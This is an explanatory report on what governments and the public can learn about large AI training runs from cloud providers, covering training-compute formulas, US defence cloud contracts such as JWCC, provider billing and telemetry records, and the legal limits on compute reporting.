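# What governments and the public can see of large AI training runs through cloud providers

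## Training compute and the parties that could report it

AI companies build their largest models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, which they often rent over a network from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A cloud provider therefore knows who rented the chips, how many, and for how long, which governments and the public mostly don't. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed several ways of using that knowledge for oversight, including know-your-customer (KYC) duties like those of banks, which would require providers to identify their customers. Most of these schemes depend on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to make a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

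### Training runs and the clusters they need

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. In a training run, a computer feeds data through the model, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Language models process data as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers usually start with one long pre-training run on general text, then do further rounds of training, called post-training, to teach the model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

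No single chip can do this for frontier models, the most capable of the day. One H100, an AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2023, would need about 8,000 years to perform 10^26 FLOP at a realistic speed. Thousands of chips can share the work, but they must keep exchanging results because they are all adjusting the same model, and slow connections leave them idle. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) estimated that 3,072 linked A100s, Nvidia's previous generation of chip, would need 84 days to train a model with a trillion parameters. Heim, Fist and colleagues wrote in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that large training runs required chips in one physical place. That constraint has since loosened somewhat. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet on machines that synchronised only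 once every 38 minutes, though at a scale far below the frontier.

A developer can get such a cluster by renting it, by having a partner build and run a dedicated site, or by owning the data centre. In 2024 Heim and colleagues pointed to OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins note in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that Meta had trained its Llama models on a private cluster. An inspector can compare a renting developer's records of a run with the cloud provider's, but has no provider's invoice to check against when the developer owns the data centre. Heim and colleagues want oversight rules to cover developers that own their data centres too, so that a company cannot escape the rules by classing its own use as internal.

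### Two ways to calculate training compute

The first method counts operations from the design of the model. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, the usual approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes in training. The paper that introduced GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), explains the six. As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, so four more. The approximation ignores the attention step, in which the model relates tokens to one another, because it accounted for less than 10% of the total in the models the paper analysed. In a mixture-of-experts model, which routes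 each token through only part of the network, P has to be the number of active parameters.

The European Commission (2025) calculates the training compute for some small models in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens takes 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The smaller model takes more compute because it is trained on more tokens, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to the size of a run.

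The second method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U its utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chip actually achieves. Utilisation falls well short of 100% because chips wait for memory and for each other. Take 32,500 H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 teraFLOP (989 × 10^12 operations) per second, running for 90 days at 40% utilisation:

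32,500 × 7,776,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 10^26 FLOP

A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used this figure as its reporting threshold. By the first formula, training a dense model with 400 billion parameters on about 42 trillion tokens would take the same amount of compute.

Utilisation is the weakest term in the estimate. The developers of Llama 3.1 reported 38–43% on H100 clusters, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), so 40% is a fair assumption for a well-run job, but not a safe one for every job. *BYOD* (2026) applied the same 40% to LLaDA, a language model of unusual design, and predicted about 77,500 chip-hours, while LLaDA's developers had reported 130,000. Utilisation would have to be 23.9% to reconcile the two figures. Nobody measured it, so *BYOD* treats that number as a check on the method. At that utilisation, the run in the example would have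 reached about 6 × 10^25 FLOP with the same chips over the same 90 days.

The two formulas can also disagree because chips do work that 6 × P × D leaves out. For the trillion-parameter model above, trained on 450 billion tokens, 6 × P × D gives 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, while chips multiplied by speed and time gives 3.6 × 10^24. Repeating the forward pass to save memory would produce a gap of this size. The European Commission lets developers leave such recomputation out.

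Policy partly determines what else counts toward the total. For the most capable models, the European Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's abilities, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and the generation of non-public synthetic data. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100. The Commission excludes failed experiments and safety tests. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning typically added about 1%, and at most about 14%, in the large cases they knew of. That was reasonable in 2024, but it has become much less so as developers have moved more of their effort into post-training.

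### Who holds the numbers

Only the developer can fill in both formulas, because it chose the parameters and the data, can log the speed of its chips, and alone knows which of its many jobs contributed to the released model. Its declaration is the richest source of information, but also the one that most depends on trust. Heim and colleagues warn that companies have growing incentives to obscure what they report. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) also points out that companies do not necessarily track the exact figure. The European Commission accepts an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, so a truthful report could put a run of exactly 10^26 FLOP anywhere from about 0.77 to 1.43 × 10^26.

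To bill a customer, a cloud provider has to know how many chips of which type the customer held and for how long. This gives N, H and L in the hardware formula, and so the most computation the customer can have performed. In the example, that is 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, the total at 100% utilisation. The bill alone does not show whether the chips trained one model or ten, or spent the 90 days answering chatbot queries. Heim and colleagues think that providers could probably distinguish these uses from technical data they already collect, without reading the customer's code. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) still lists the classification and verification of computing workloads as unsolved problems.

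Chip-export paperwork gives some information about the number of chips (N) and very little else. In the United States it goes to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. A licence application identifies a buyer, a destination and a quantity of chips. It may be filed long before any particular run, and it cannot show who rents the chips later. Chips for a cluster inside the United States need no export licence, so this source gives almost no information about the largest American sites. The paperwork also doesn't accurately record smuggled chips. One expert whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed reasoned that any smuggled chips in China were probably going into private clusters, since a public cloud provider that openly broke the rules would endanger its business with Nvidia.

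The remaining source is outside estimates, such as those in the public database of models kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes the methods. Epoch AI applies either formula when a developer has published enough, and otherwise it can work backwards from a model's test scores. For OpenAI's ImageGPT, it started from a published figure of roughly 2,500 chip-days on an older Nvidia chip, assumed the number format and a utilisation of 30%, and arrived at 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI gives its best-documented figures a 90% interval of a factor of three either way, and its most speculative ones, which include GPT-4, a factor of 31. A speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP would thus run from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27. That range is too wide to establish whether a particular developer was required to report, though such estimates are useful for charting a trend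 over many models.

### One agency, the whole government, the public

One government office may know about a training run that others don't. When a developer notifies the European Commission's AI Office, the Commission undertakes to keep what it learns in supervision confidential, partly to protect trade secrets and public security. In the United States, BIS may have a chip shipment on file, while the Pentagon holds records of what it buys from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under its main cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC). One agency could have a chip count and another a customer's name, with neither able to work out the size of a run. Agencies can form a fuller picture only from records they may lawfully share, and only if someone combines them.

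Some information may never reach an agency, even if a provider has recorded it. Heim and colleagues think providers should often keep records internally and hand them over only when an authority lawfully demands them.

The public sees what developers choose to publish, what the law requires them to publish, and what outsiders can infer. Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted the world's public cloud regions in October 2023 and found 187, of which 101 offered AI chips. They could not establish how many chips each region had. They interviewed ten experts, including three at the largest cloud providers, but none was willing or able to give a number.

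### Reasons for wanting the information

Information about training compute could give governments early warning, because developers can estimate compute before a run begins, whereas they can't test a model's capabilities until it exists. Developers need this estimate anyway to plan a run that uses tens of thousands of chips. Information from compute suppliers could also help with enforcement. If a law attaches duties to models above a certain size, an authority needs some way to discover developers that don't come forward, and a supplier's records are an obvious place to look. A third use is export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese developer may be able to rent the same chips in another country without importing anything, and the company renting them out is best placed to notice.

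*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) broadly supports oversight through computing but warns that it could threaten privacy, leak commercially sensitive information and concentrate power. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that merely requiring developers to register large projects has little downside and would greatly help governments monitor the field. That seems right for registration, but the argument doesn't extend to continuous inspection of what cloud customers do with their chips, where the privacy objection is much stronger.

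### Whether compute is worth watching

All of this assumes that large training runs deserve attention. Heim and Koessler argue that they do because compute correlates with risk. More compute lowers a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting data. Lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk, because the model can do more harm if misused and more people come to rely on it. They concede that every link is imperfect and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They still find it useful because it is easy to measure, it is available early, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it. A developer who deliberately uses less compute with the same method also gets a worse model.

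More recent evidence partly supports the link between compute and capability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compared models before and after post-training. Raw pre-trained models that used more compute often did not score better, but the best performance developers reached after post-training rose quite consistently with pre-training compute. Compute is therefore a better guide to how good a model could become than to how good a given model is. A model's potential is arguably what a regulator needs to know when deciding whom to question.

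The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), holds that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and that fixed thresholds are shortsighted. Each year, better algorithms reach the same ability with fewer operations. A model can also improve after training if it uses more computing on each answer, but none of the training thresholds surveyed in *Beyond Training* (2026) account for this. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. The European Commission lets developers leave out the compute that trained the large model, so the declared figure for a distilled model may be modest even though its ability depends on an enormous run. That run would still have been visible to somebody, but perhaps at another company and in another country.

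OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less pre-training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) concludes from this that frontier capability no longer depends on massive pre-training. But OpenAI made up the difference with heavier post-training, which also runs on chips and counts as training compute under the European definition. GPT-5 is therefore a good argument against counting pre-training alone, but a weaker one against counting training compute as a whole.

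Lowering the threshold does not make compute a better proxy for risk. *Small models, big threats* (2026) calculates that the compute used for a single academic biomedical experiment could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content, enough for a large disinformation campaign. A limit strict enough to prevent the campaign would also block the experiment. Monitoring large runs therefore cannot address harms of this kind, however good the data.

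*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that some researchers favour compute thresholds if governments design them well, some oppose them outright, and some would accept them only alongside more direct measures of risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes the last position, accepting compute as a low-effort first screen for developers who may deserve a closer look. Such a screen can still work if the compute estimate is off by 30% or even a factor of two, but not if it misses the run altogether.

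## Who holds US defence cloud contracts, and what the contracts record

The US Department of Defense buys computing from some of the same companies that rent chips to AI developers. The public records of these purchases cover spending well but contain very little information about the computing. They are still an obvious place to look for information about large clusters, because private cloud deals mostly leave no public records.

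### The four holders of JWCC

The Pentagon's main cloud contract, JWCC, dates from December 2022. *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle* (Copp and O'Brien, 2022) reported that it followed a failed attempt to give the work to a single company. Microsoft won the earlier contract, JEDI, and Amazon challenged the award in court, questioning whether President Trump's hostility to its chief executive had influenced the outcome. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021, saying that technology had changed. It then divided the replacement among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

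JWCC has a ceiling of $9 billion, but the Pentagon does not have to order anything under it. The contract sets general terms, and military offices buy what they need through task orders, for which the four companies compete. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's computing, manages the process. Alee Long, DISA's programme manager for JWCC, said orders take an average of 45 business days to award, according to AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud* (2026). A General Services Administration (GSA) purchasing guide describes JWCC as the route for all new defence cloud requirements, with existing work moving to it as older contracts expire.

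Orders have grown quickly. DISA officials put the total at more than $3 billion in August 2025 and, as Perez reported for the trade publication MeriTalk, at more than $3.9 billion as of the end of that fiscal year. By June 2026 the total had reached 205 task orders worth a little over $7.2 billion, according to Jeff Marshall, DISA's director of hosting and computing, in MeriTalk's *DISA’s Marshall Says Unified Cloud Marketplace Will Expand DOD Cloud Access*. If the ceiling applies to the same measure, about $1.8 billion remained.

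The $7.2 billion is a "lifecycle" value, however, and obligations, the money the government has legally committed, are much lower. Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026) cites data from GovTribe, a company that compiles federal contract records, showing only about $1 billion in obligations. Amazon had $564 million (55%), Microsoft had $291 million (28%), and Google and Oracle shared the remaining 17%. Part of the gap presumably comes from multi-year orders that are funded in stages. Some may also come from orders that appear late in public data or never appear. Any estimate of a company's dependence on military work based on JWCC will vary greatly with the total used, because one is about seven times the other.

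The Navy has changed how it uses the contract. In December 2025 it awarded competitive task orders to Google and Oracle. *Department of the Navy Awards Cloud Computing Task Orders* (Gamboa and Nguyen, 2025) presented these as an expansion of a cloud portfolio that also included Microsoft and Amazon. In June 2026 the Navy's cloud office, Neptune, announced task orders with all four companies in a statement carried by the military media service DVIDS. Neptune is moving the Navy's cloud costs onto one dedicated order per provider, which it expects to bring larger discounts, faster purchasing, and better oversight of spending.

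Neptune should get a better view, but the public's view may well get worse, because a single order covering many projects reveals less about each of them than separate orders would. An outsider might learn how much the Navy had ordered from Google, but not whether the order was for a payroll system or a machine-learning cluster.

### Where JWCC Next stands

DISA intended its next cloud contract, JWCC Next, to bring in more companies. In August 2025 John Hale, then DISA's chief of product management and development, said the aim was to expose the military services to "more and more of the cloud providers", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon officials gearing up for JWCC Next enterprise cloud program solicitation*. He planned to invite bids in early 2026 and make an award in early 2027. Hale wouldn't say how many companies might win places, since that depended on who bid.

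The schedule has slipped and the plan has changed. DISA's *2025 Forecast To Industry* (2025) already put the invitation to bid in April to June 2026 and the award a year later. DISA has since renamed the project the JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace and split it into two contracts. The first, Core, is the direct successor to JWCC. DISA invited bids for it in September 2026, with a deadline of 6 October and a ceiling of $21.6 billion over up to ten years. Marshall has projected an award between July and September 2027.

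Core does not open the field to many more companies. According to MeriTalk's *DISA Opens Bidding on $21.6B UCM Core Cloud Contract*, DISA has limited it to US-based "hyperscale" providers, meaning the few companies with vast general-purpose data centres around the world. A fifth company could still win a place. AFCEA's account of DISA's plans mentions IBM as an example of a large US cloud company whose services Core might include, but this is not evidence that IBM has bid.

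The second contract, Premier, would do more than Core to widen the range of suppliers. Part of it will cover software, development platforms and infrastructure from smaller cloud companies that already have the Pentagon's provisional security authorisation. Another part is meant for start-ups and other suppliers of new technology, which could begin joining while they seek authorisation. A company that mainly rents out AI chips might therefore join Premier even if it is too small or specialised for Core. Washington Technology reports that DISA expects to invite bids only in the first quarter of 2027 and to make awards in the third.

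In early October 2026, the four companies that won places on JWCC in 2022 are still its only prime contractors. Sources disagree on how long JWCC can run. The Department of Defense's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Performance Work Statement*, which sets out what the contractors must do, gives a three-year base period and two optional extra years, ending on 27 November 2027. Copp and O'Brien reported an estimated completion date of June 2028, and MeriTalk calls JWCC a ten-year contract. If JWCC ends in November 2027, an award of Core in the summer of that year would leave between two and five months for the handover.

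### One task order in the public record

An order from the Missile Defense Agency, which develops US defences against ballistic missiles, shows what an outsider can learn about a single purchase. OrangeSlices, a site that tracks government contracts, reproduces two sets of details about the order, one from before the award and one from after it, in *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026).

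The first appeared in April 2026, before the order had a number. It described a requirement for cloud services at several levels of secrecy, from sensitive but unclassified to top secret with special access restrictions. The services included computing, memory, storage, networking, databases, security tools, and artificial intelligence and machine learning. The agency wanted them for purposes including research, development and testing, and for an effort named Next-Generation Missile Defense.

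In July the details of the award followed:

| Published field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Company | Amazon Web Services |
| Total value | $397,588,352.08 |
| Funding agency | Missile Defense Agency |
| Number of bidders | 1 |
| Award number | HC105026F0010 |
| Parent contract | HC105023D0005 (JWCC) |

The order lasts two and a half years. According to OrangeSlices, the Pentagon withholds details of its awards for up to 90 days for security reasons, so the public may learn of an order only after work has begun. In this case, a careful reader could have guessed the winner in April, because the notice published then already included the parent contract number that the July details link to Amazon.

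JWCC was partly intended to make its four holders compete, but there was only one bidder, and the record gives no reason. Perhaps only Amazon could meet the secrecy requirements, or perhaps the agency already had systems on Amazon's cloud that would have been expensive to move. The April notice mentions the agency's "current and future" cloud environment, and "Segment 2" in the title suggests there was a first segment, but neither is enough to establish the reason.

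Someone trying to detect a training run would learn more from the details that aren't published. These include the type and number of chips, the hours of use, the location, and how the $398 million is divided between storage, databases, AI and everything else. The phrase "artificial intelligence and machine learning" could mean training a new model or sending questions to one that a commercial developer has already trained.

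A rough calculation shows how little the price narrows things down. Suppose, unrealistically, that the agency spent the whole sum on H100 chips at $3 per chip-hour, a price assumed here only for illustration. It would get about 133 million chip-hours, the equivalent of some 6,000 chips running continuously for two and a half years. By the hardware formula, at 40% utilisation, that comes to

(133 × 10^6 × 3,600) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP

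which is nearly twice the reporting threshold in the revoked 2023 executive order. If 1% of the money went on AI chips, the total would be about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the chips might spend all of it answering queries. The public record is consistent with both cases, and also with no training whatsoever. Given the long list of other services, something near the bottom of the range is much more likely, but that is a judgement from the description of the order and not something the price can establish.

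More detailed accounting codes would help a little. The U.S. Army's *Army Information Technology Solutions and Services Mandatory Performance Work Statement Language* (2025) tells Army offices to label each line of a new cloud purchase with a standard product and service code, so that the Army can report its cloud spending more accurately. These codes can separate one category of service from another, but they still classify only spending. The guidance also exempts contracts that support activities under Title 50, the part of US law that covers most intelligence work, so it leaves out some of the purchases outsiders would most like to understand.

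### What the Pentagon learns as a customer

The buyer knows far more than the public. A military office that rents chips knows what it ordered, and its bills show what it used. It also knows what the work is for, because its own staff or contractors are doing it. For its own training run, the Pentagon could in principle fill in the whole hardware formula. If it also chose the model and the data, it could fill in the other formula too.

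No single office necessarily has all this information, because someone would have to collect the figures from more than 200 task orders across the department. The Navy's reorganisation suggests that its earlier arrangements gave an incomplete picture even of spending. The next contract, Core, may improve matters, since MeriTalk reports that bidders must cover financial management and "centralized management and distributed control". But a system built to control budgets would not necessarily record which jobs trained a model, so an office that wanted that figure would probably have to ask for it.

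The Pentagon also learns about providers through security checks. Before a provider can host sensitive military data, the Pentagon must accredit its systems for the relevant "impact level", a grade of sensitivity. Level 5 covers sensitive unclassified information and level 6 covers information classified as secret. Long told AFCEA that most JWCC work falls into these two levels. Gamboa and Nguyen write that Google's and Oracle's services were accredited up to level 6 when the Navy placed its orders with them in 2025. For the most sensitive work, the performance work statement also requires staff with top secret clearance, and the Pentagon must approve the places where the provider does the work.

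From all of this, the Pentagon learns where its data is stored, who can access it and how well the provider protects it. An accreditor can assess these things without counting AI chips or knowing how long a particular customer used them. Routine contract monitoring is narrower still. In its plan for checking quality, DISA (2021) says the purpose is to ensure that the government receives the services it is paying for.

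Two of JWCC's security clauses come closest to letting the Pentagon look at a provider's other customers. The first requires the provider to give the Pentagon access to its facilities, operations, documentation, databases and personnel "used in performance of this contract". The government may use this access for inspections, investigations and audits that protect military data and systems, or to preserve evidence of a crime. The second allows government hackers to stage mock attacks on "both the DoD and Contractor parts of the cloud infrastructure", at times and places the Pentagon chooses.

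The inspection clause grants strong powers, but inspectors may see only what is "used in performance" of the contract, and only for the purpose of protecting military data. The first limit excludes a data hall full of chips that an AI developer rents and no military office uses. Shared systems are harder to classify. If a provider kept military and commercial accounts in one billing database, that database would arguably fall within the clause, and an inspector might come across an AI developer's name in it. The second limit would still apply, because finding out how much compute the developer had used would not help protect military data.

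A team that breaks into the provider's part of the infrastructure in a mock attack could also learn something about the machines there, perhaps including how many there are. But the clause is meant to find weaknesses. It is poorly suited to monitoring training runs, and it does not require the provider to hand over customer lists or usage records. Neither this clause nor the previous one can reasonably be read as a reporting requirement. A separate term elsewhere in the contract or in a particular task order could go further, but it would have to do so explicitly.

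JWCC also bars the provider from disclosing non-public government information to anyone without authorisation, and the performance work statement explicitly includes information about the department's data processing. If such information gets out, the provider must tell the contracting officer within 24 hours. So a cloud company that knew a military office was training a large model couldn't tell a civilian regulator or the public without authorisation.

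### Do the same companies host frontier training?

Some US defence contractors also host AI training, but the hosting is much harder to document than the defence contracts. The Pentagon publishes the names of its prime contractors. No equivalent public register lists the companies that host each developer's training, and the best-documented hosting arrangements are already some years old. The table therefore gives the date or basis of each entry, and it may be incomplete for late 2026.

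| Developer | Where it trains, as far as documented | Basis | Does the host hold JWCC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | Partnership described by Heim and colleagues in 2024 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Amazon and Google | Partnerships described by Heim and colleagues in 2024 | Yes, both |
| Google | Its own data centres | Inferred, since Google both develops models and runs a cloud | Yes |
| Meta | A private cluster, for its Llama models | Lehdonvirta and colleagues | No |

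All three outside hosts in the table hold JWCC contracts. Oracle, the fourth holder, is missing from the middle column, but this may only be because the evidence is old, and it gives no reason to think Oracle hosts no frontier training. A developer can also rent from several companies at once or switch companies between models. By late 2026, any of these developers may have added a host with no defence contract, such as a company that mainly rents out AI chips.

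The documented overlap is not very surprising, because few companies can supply either the military or a frontier developer. JWCC requires its holders to provide computing worldwide and at every classification level, which only a very large cloud company could hope to do. A developer training a frontier model needs a supplier that can finance and run tens of thousands of chips. The overlap alone is therefore weak evidence that military contracts have shaped where developers train, or that developers have chosen a host because of its military business.

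The Pentagon's records don't cover a developer's training, even when the developer's cloud provider holds a JWCC contract. Microsoft's sales to OpenAI and the Navy are separate, and only the Navy's order belongs in a JWCC record. Microsoft's own accounts would cover both, so Pentagon officials would have to ask Microsoft what OpenAI had rented.

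## What a cloud provider's ordinary records show about a training run

If officials asked a cloud provider about one of its customers, the company could answer a good deal from the records it already keeps to send accurate bills, catch fraud and keep its machines running. Heim and colleagues listed these records in 2024, using the privacy policies of large and small providers and conversations with people in the industry.

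### From the account to the electricity meter

A provider's file on a customer typically includes names, addresses, phone numbers, bank or card details and tax identifiers, and sometimes an official identity document. The provider also logs when people use the account, and from which devices and internet addresses. A customer can fake much of this information. A real company may also hold the account for somebody else, so the account holder isn't always the one training the model.

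The number of chips ordered and the hours billed are much harder to fake, because the provider assigns the machines itself. Providers bill some machines by the second or the hour and reserve others for days or months at a time. Customers pay for reserved chips even when they sit idle, so the hours billed can exceed the hours the chips were used.

The network layout helps to interpret the order, because the provider knows which machines can exchange data fast enough to work on the same job. Tens of thousands of AI chips suggest a large training run if they share one fast network, but not if they are scattered in small groups. Providers also meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, and some track the traffic between machines inside it. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to involve heavy traffic inside the cluster and little with the internet. A chatbot service, by contrast,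 has to exchange data with its users all day.

Chips draw far more power when working than when idle, but power use does not rise in strict proportion to the computation, so a monthly electricity total gives only a rough check on the other records. Much finer readings can reveal training, according to simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), though the method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second. The European Union already requires operators of data centres with 500 kilowatts or more of computing equipment to report their energy use and data traffic, but totals for a whole site do not separate one customer from another.

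Some providers also record how busy each chip is, but whether they can depends on the kind of rental. Often the provider runs management software beneath the customer's programs and can take readings from there. In a "bare metal" rental, the customer controls all the software on the machine, so the provider has to rely on what it can measure from outside, such as power and network traffic.

Heim and colleagues found that providers keep these records for as long as the law or their own business requires. An invoice will probably be kept for years as a financial record, but a provider may have little reason to keep last year's network readings. An investigator who arrives late could find only the invoice, which is one reason Heim and colleagues want legislation on what providers must retain.

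### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for cloud providers in AI regulation.

| Role | What the provider does | How feasible Heim and colleagues thought it in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects customers' models and data from theft and attack | Feasible against opportunistic attackers, but not against state-backed hackers |
| Record keeper | Keeps high-level records of who used how much computing | Highly feasible, since providers already do it |
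| Verifier | Checks a customer's identity, type of work and compute use | Likely feasible, except for details of code and data |
| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off a customer that breaks the rules | Highly feasible for a whole account, but not for one particular model |

Other industries offer precedents. Airlines keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding to some people, and banks do much the same for money. Neither industry decides on its own authority who is a terrorist or a money launderer. Heim and colleagues likewise want regulators to set the rules that providers apply.

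The important difference here is between keeping records and verifying. A record keeper stores what its systems produce anyway, while a verifier has to compare it with something, usually a claim by the customer. If a developer says that it used its chips to train several models, each too small to report, the provider could check whether the machines worked in separate groups, as the claim implies, or all together. An enforcer could go further and refuse to supply chips for a very large run until the developer proved that it had notified the government. Reporting to the government is a separate duty, which a law could attach to any of these roles or leave out.

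Verification depends on whether non-confidential data can reveal both the type and the size of a customer's work, as Heim and colleagues claim. The number of chips and the network layout give a first indication of the type, and researchers have tried to improve on it with readings from the chips, as in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). The customer's bill is the obvious starting point for estimating the size.

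### What 70.2 million chip-hours can establish

Consider a customer whose bill shows 70.2 million H100-hours, the total for the earlier example of 32,500 chips running for 90 days. With U again standing for utilisation, the hardware formula gives

(70.2 × 10^6 × 3,600) × (989 × 10^12) × U ≈ 2.5 × 10^26 × U FLOP

| Utilisation | Training compute, if all the hours went to one model | Compared with a threshold of 10^26 |
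|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Below |
| 40% | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP | At the threshold |
| 50% | 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP | Above |

The invoice would be identical in all three cases. Even the fairly narrow range reported for Llama 3.1, 38–43%, runs from just below the threshold to just above it. Billing records alone therefore cannot show whether this customer had to report.

Besides utilisation, the bill doesn't show how many hours went to failed experiments or what numerical precision the chips used. The European Commission lets developers leave failed experiments out of the total, so if the customer achieved 50% utilisation but spent a fifth of the hours on them, the total would fall back to 10^26 FLOP. The 989 teraFLOP peak applies to 16-bit numbers, and an H100 can process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, so the ceiling of 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP applies only to 16-bit work.

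A bill can show that a customer did not cross the 10^26 FLOP threshold much more reliably than it can show that one did. At 100% utilisation, which no real job reaches, 10^26 FLOP would take about 28 million H100-hours with 16-bit numbers, or 14 million with 8-bit numbers. A customer billed for less than the lower figure cannot have crossed the threshold on that provider's chips. Few customers of any provider rent that much, so this rules out nearly all of them.

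An official who looked only at customers with 60,000 H100s would miss some of the runs that the 10^26 FLOP threshold was supposed to catch. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of that size needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. But with a peak of 989 teraFLOP per second per chip, that many chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and roughly 38,000 would be enough at the same utilisation and duration.

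A provider can narrow the estimate by reading utilisation directly from the chips. Heim and colleagues call this an empirical estimate, rather than a theoretical one based on the hardware and the hours. It still gives only an upper limit for any one model, so the provider also needs the customer's declaration, which it can then check for consistency with its records.

A customer could also try to prove that it did not do a large run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that data-centre operators keep a register of workloads and show that a large enough share of their chip-hours went to other work. In the example, a customer who could account for 60% of its chip-hours as chatbot queries would have about 28 million chip-hours left, too few to reach 10^26 FLOP with 16-bit numbers. An inspector could test entries in the register by rerunning part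 of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust. The rerun would need the customer's code and data, which ordinary records don't include.

### What the records leave out

A cloud provider could not tell what a model is for from even a perfect count of the operations used to train it. One company training a model to predict the weather and another training one to write malicious software could rent the same chips for the same number of hours.

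The records don't identify the training data either. A provider can see that many terabytes arrived, but not whether they contained novels or gene sequences. The revoked 2023 executive order required developers to report whether they had trained large models on biological sequence data, and billing records could not have confirmed their answers. The records also don't include a model's test results, so they can show that a customer had enough compute to build a very capable model, but not that the customer succeeded.

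A provider's records also omit work done elsewhere, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies as their main limitation. If a customer starts from a model that somebody else trained, the provider sees only the additional training. If a customer divides a run among several providers, each sees only its own share. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to look at the speed of computation as well as the total. A customer that rents an enormous cluster for a few weeks and then moves to another provider may stay under a threshold for total computation at both, but the size of the cluster would still be conspicuous.

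### Usage data and customer content

To fill most of these gaps, a provider would have to look at what the customer stores and runs on its machines. This content includes the training data, the code and the model itself. Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, that the law treats such content very differently from usage data, such as the amount of compute a customer bought and the provider's usage logs.

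The three largest US providers have built this distinction into their contracts and products. According to Lu, Amazon does not look at customers' content without their consent and discloses it only when legally required. Microsoft denies its staff access by default and promises not to build backdoors, or hidden ways around its own encryption. Google encrypts stored content by default, although Lu finds its terms less explicit about when it may access customer data. All three also sell confidential computing, in which the hardware shields data from the provider even while the chips are processing it. A provider may therefore be unable to inspect a customer's model, even if a regulator asks it to.

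Customers could eventually use the same shielded hardware to answer some of the questions that billing records leave open. For instance, a customer could prove that it didn't train on a certain dataset without revealing anything else. In 2024, Heim and colleagues considered this promising but unproven in commercial use.

Detailed readings of chips and network links fall somewhere between usage data, such as a count of chip-hours, and content, such as a file of training text. They contain none of the customer's files, but the traffic pattern depends on how the developer has divided the model among its chips, which may be a valuable secret. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some technical readings could expose details of a customer's data. A reporting rule would do better to list the exact measurements it requires than to rely on a general term like "metadata".

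### Whether a reporting duty would be constitutional

Lu is mainly concerned that US regulators will ask for more than usage data. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, and it normally restricts a private company only if the company is acting as the government's agent. The closest precedents concern images of child abuse. Federal law requires online platforms to report such images when they find them, but not to search for them. Several appeals courts have held that platforms that search voluntarily are not government agents. By analogy, a cloud provider could safely report a training run that it already knew about. A law requiring it to examine customers' models would be riskier, because Lu found no public sign that providers do this for their own purposes.

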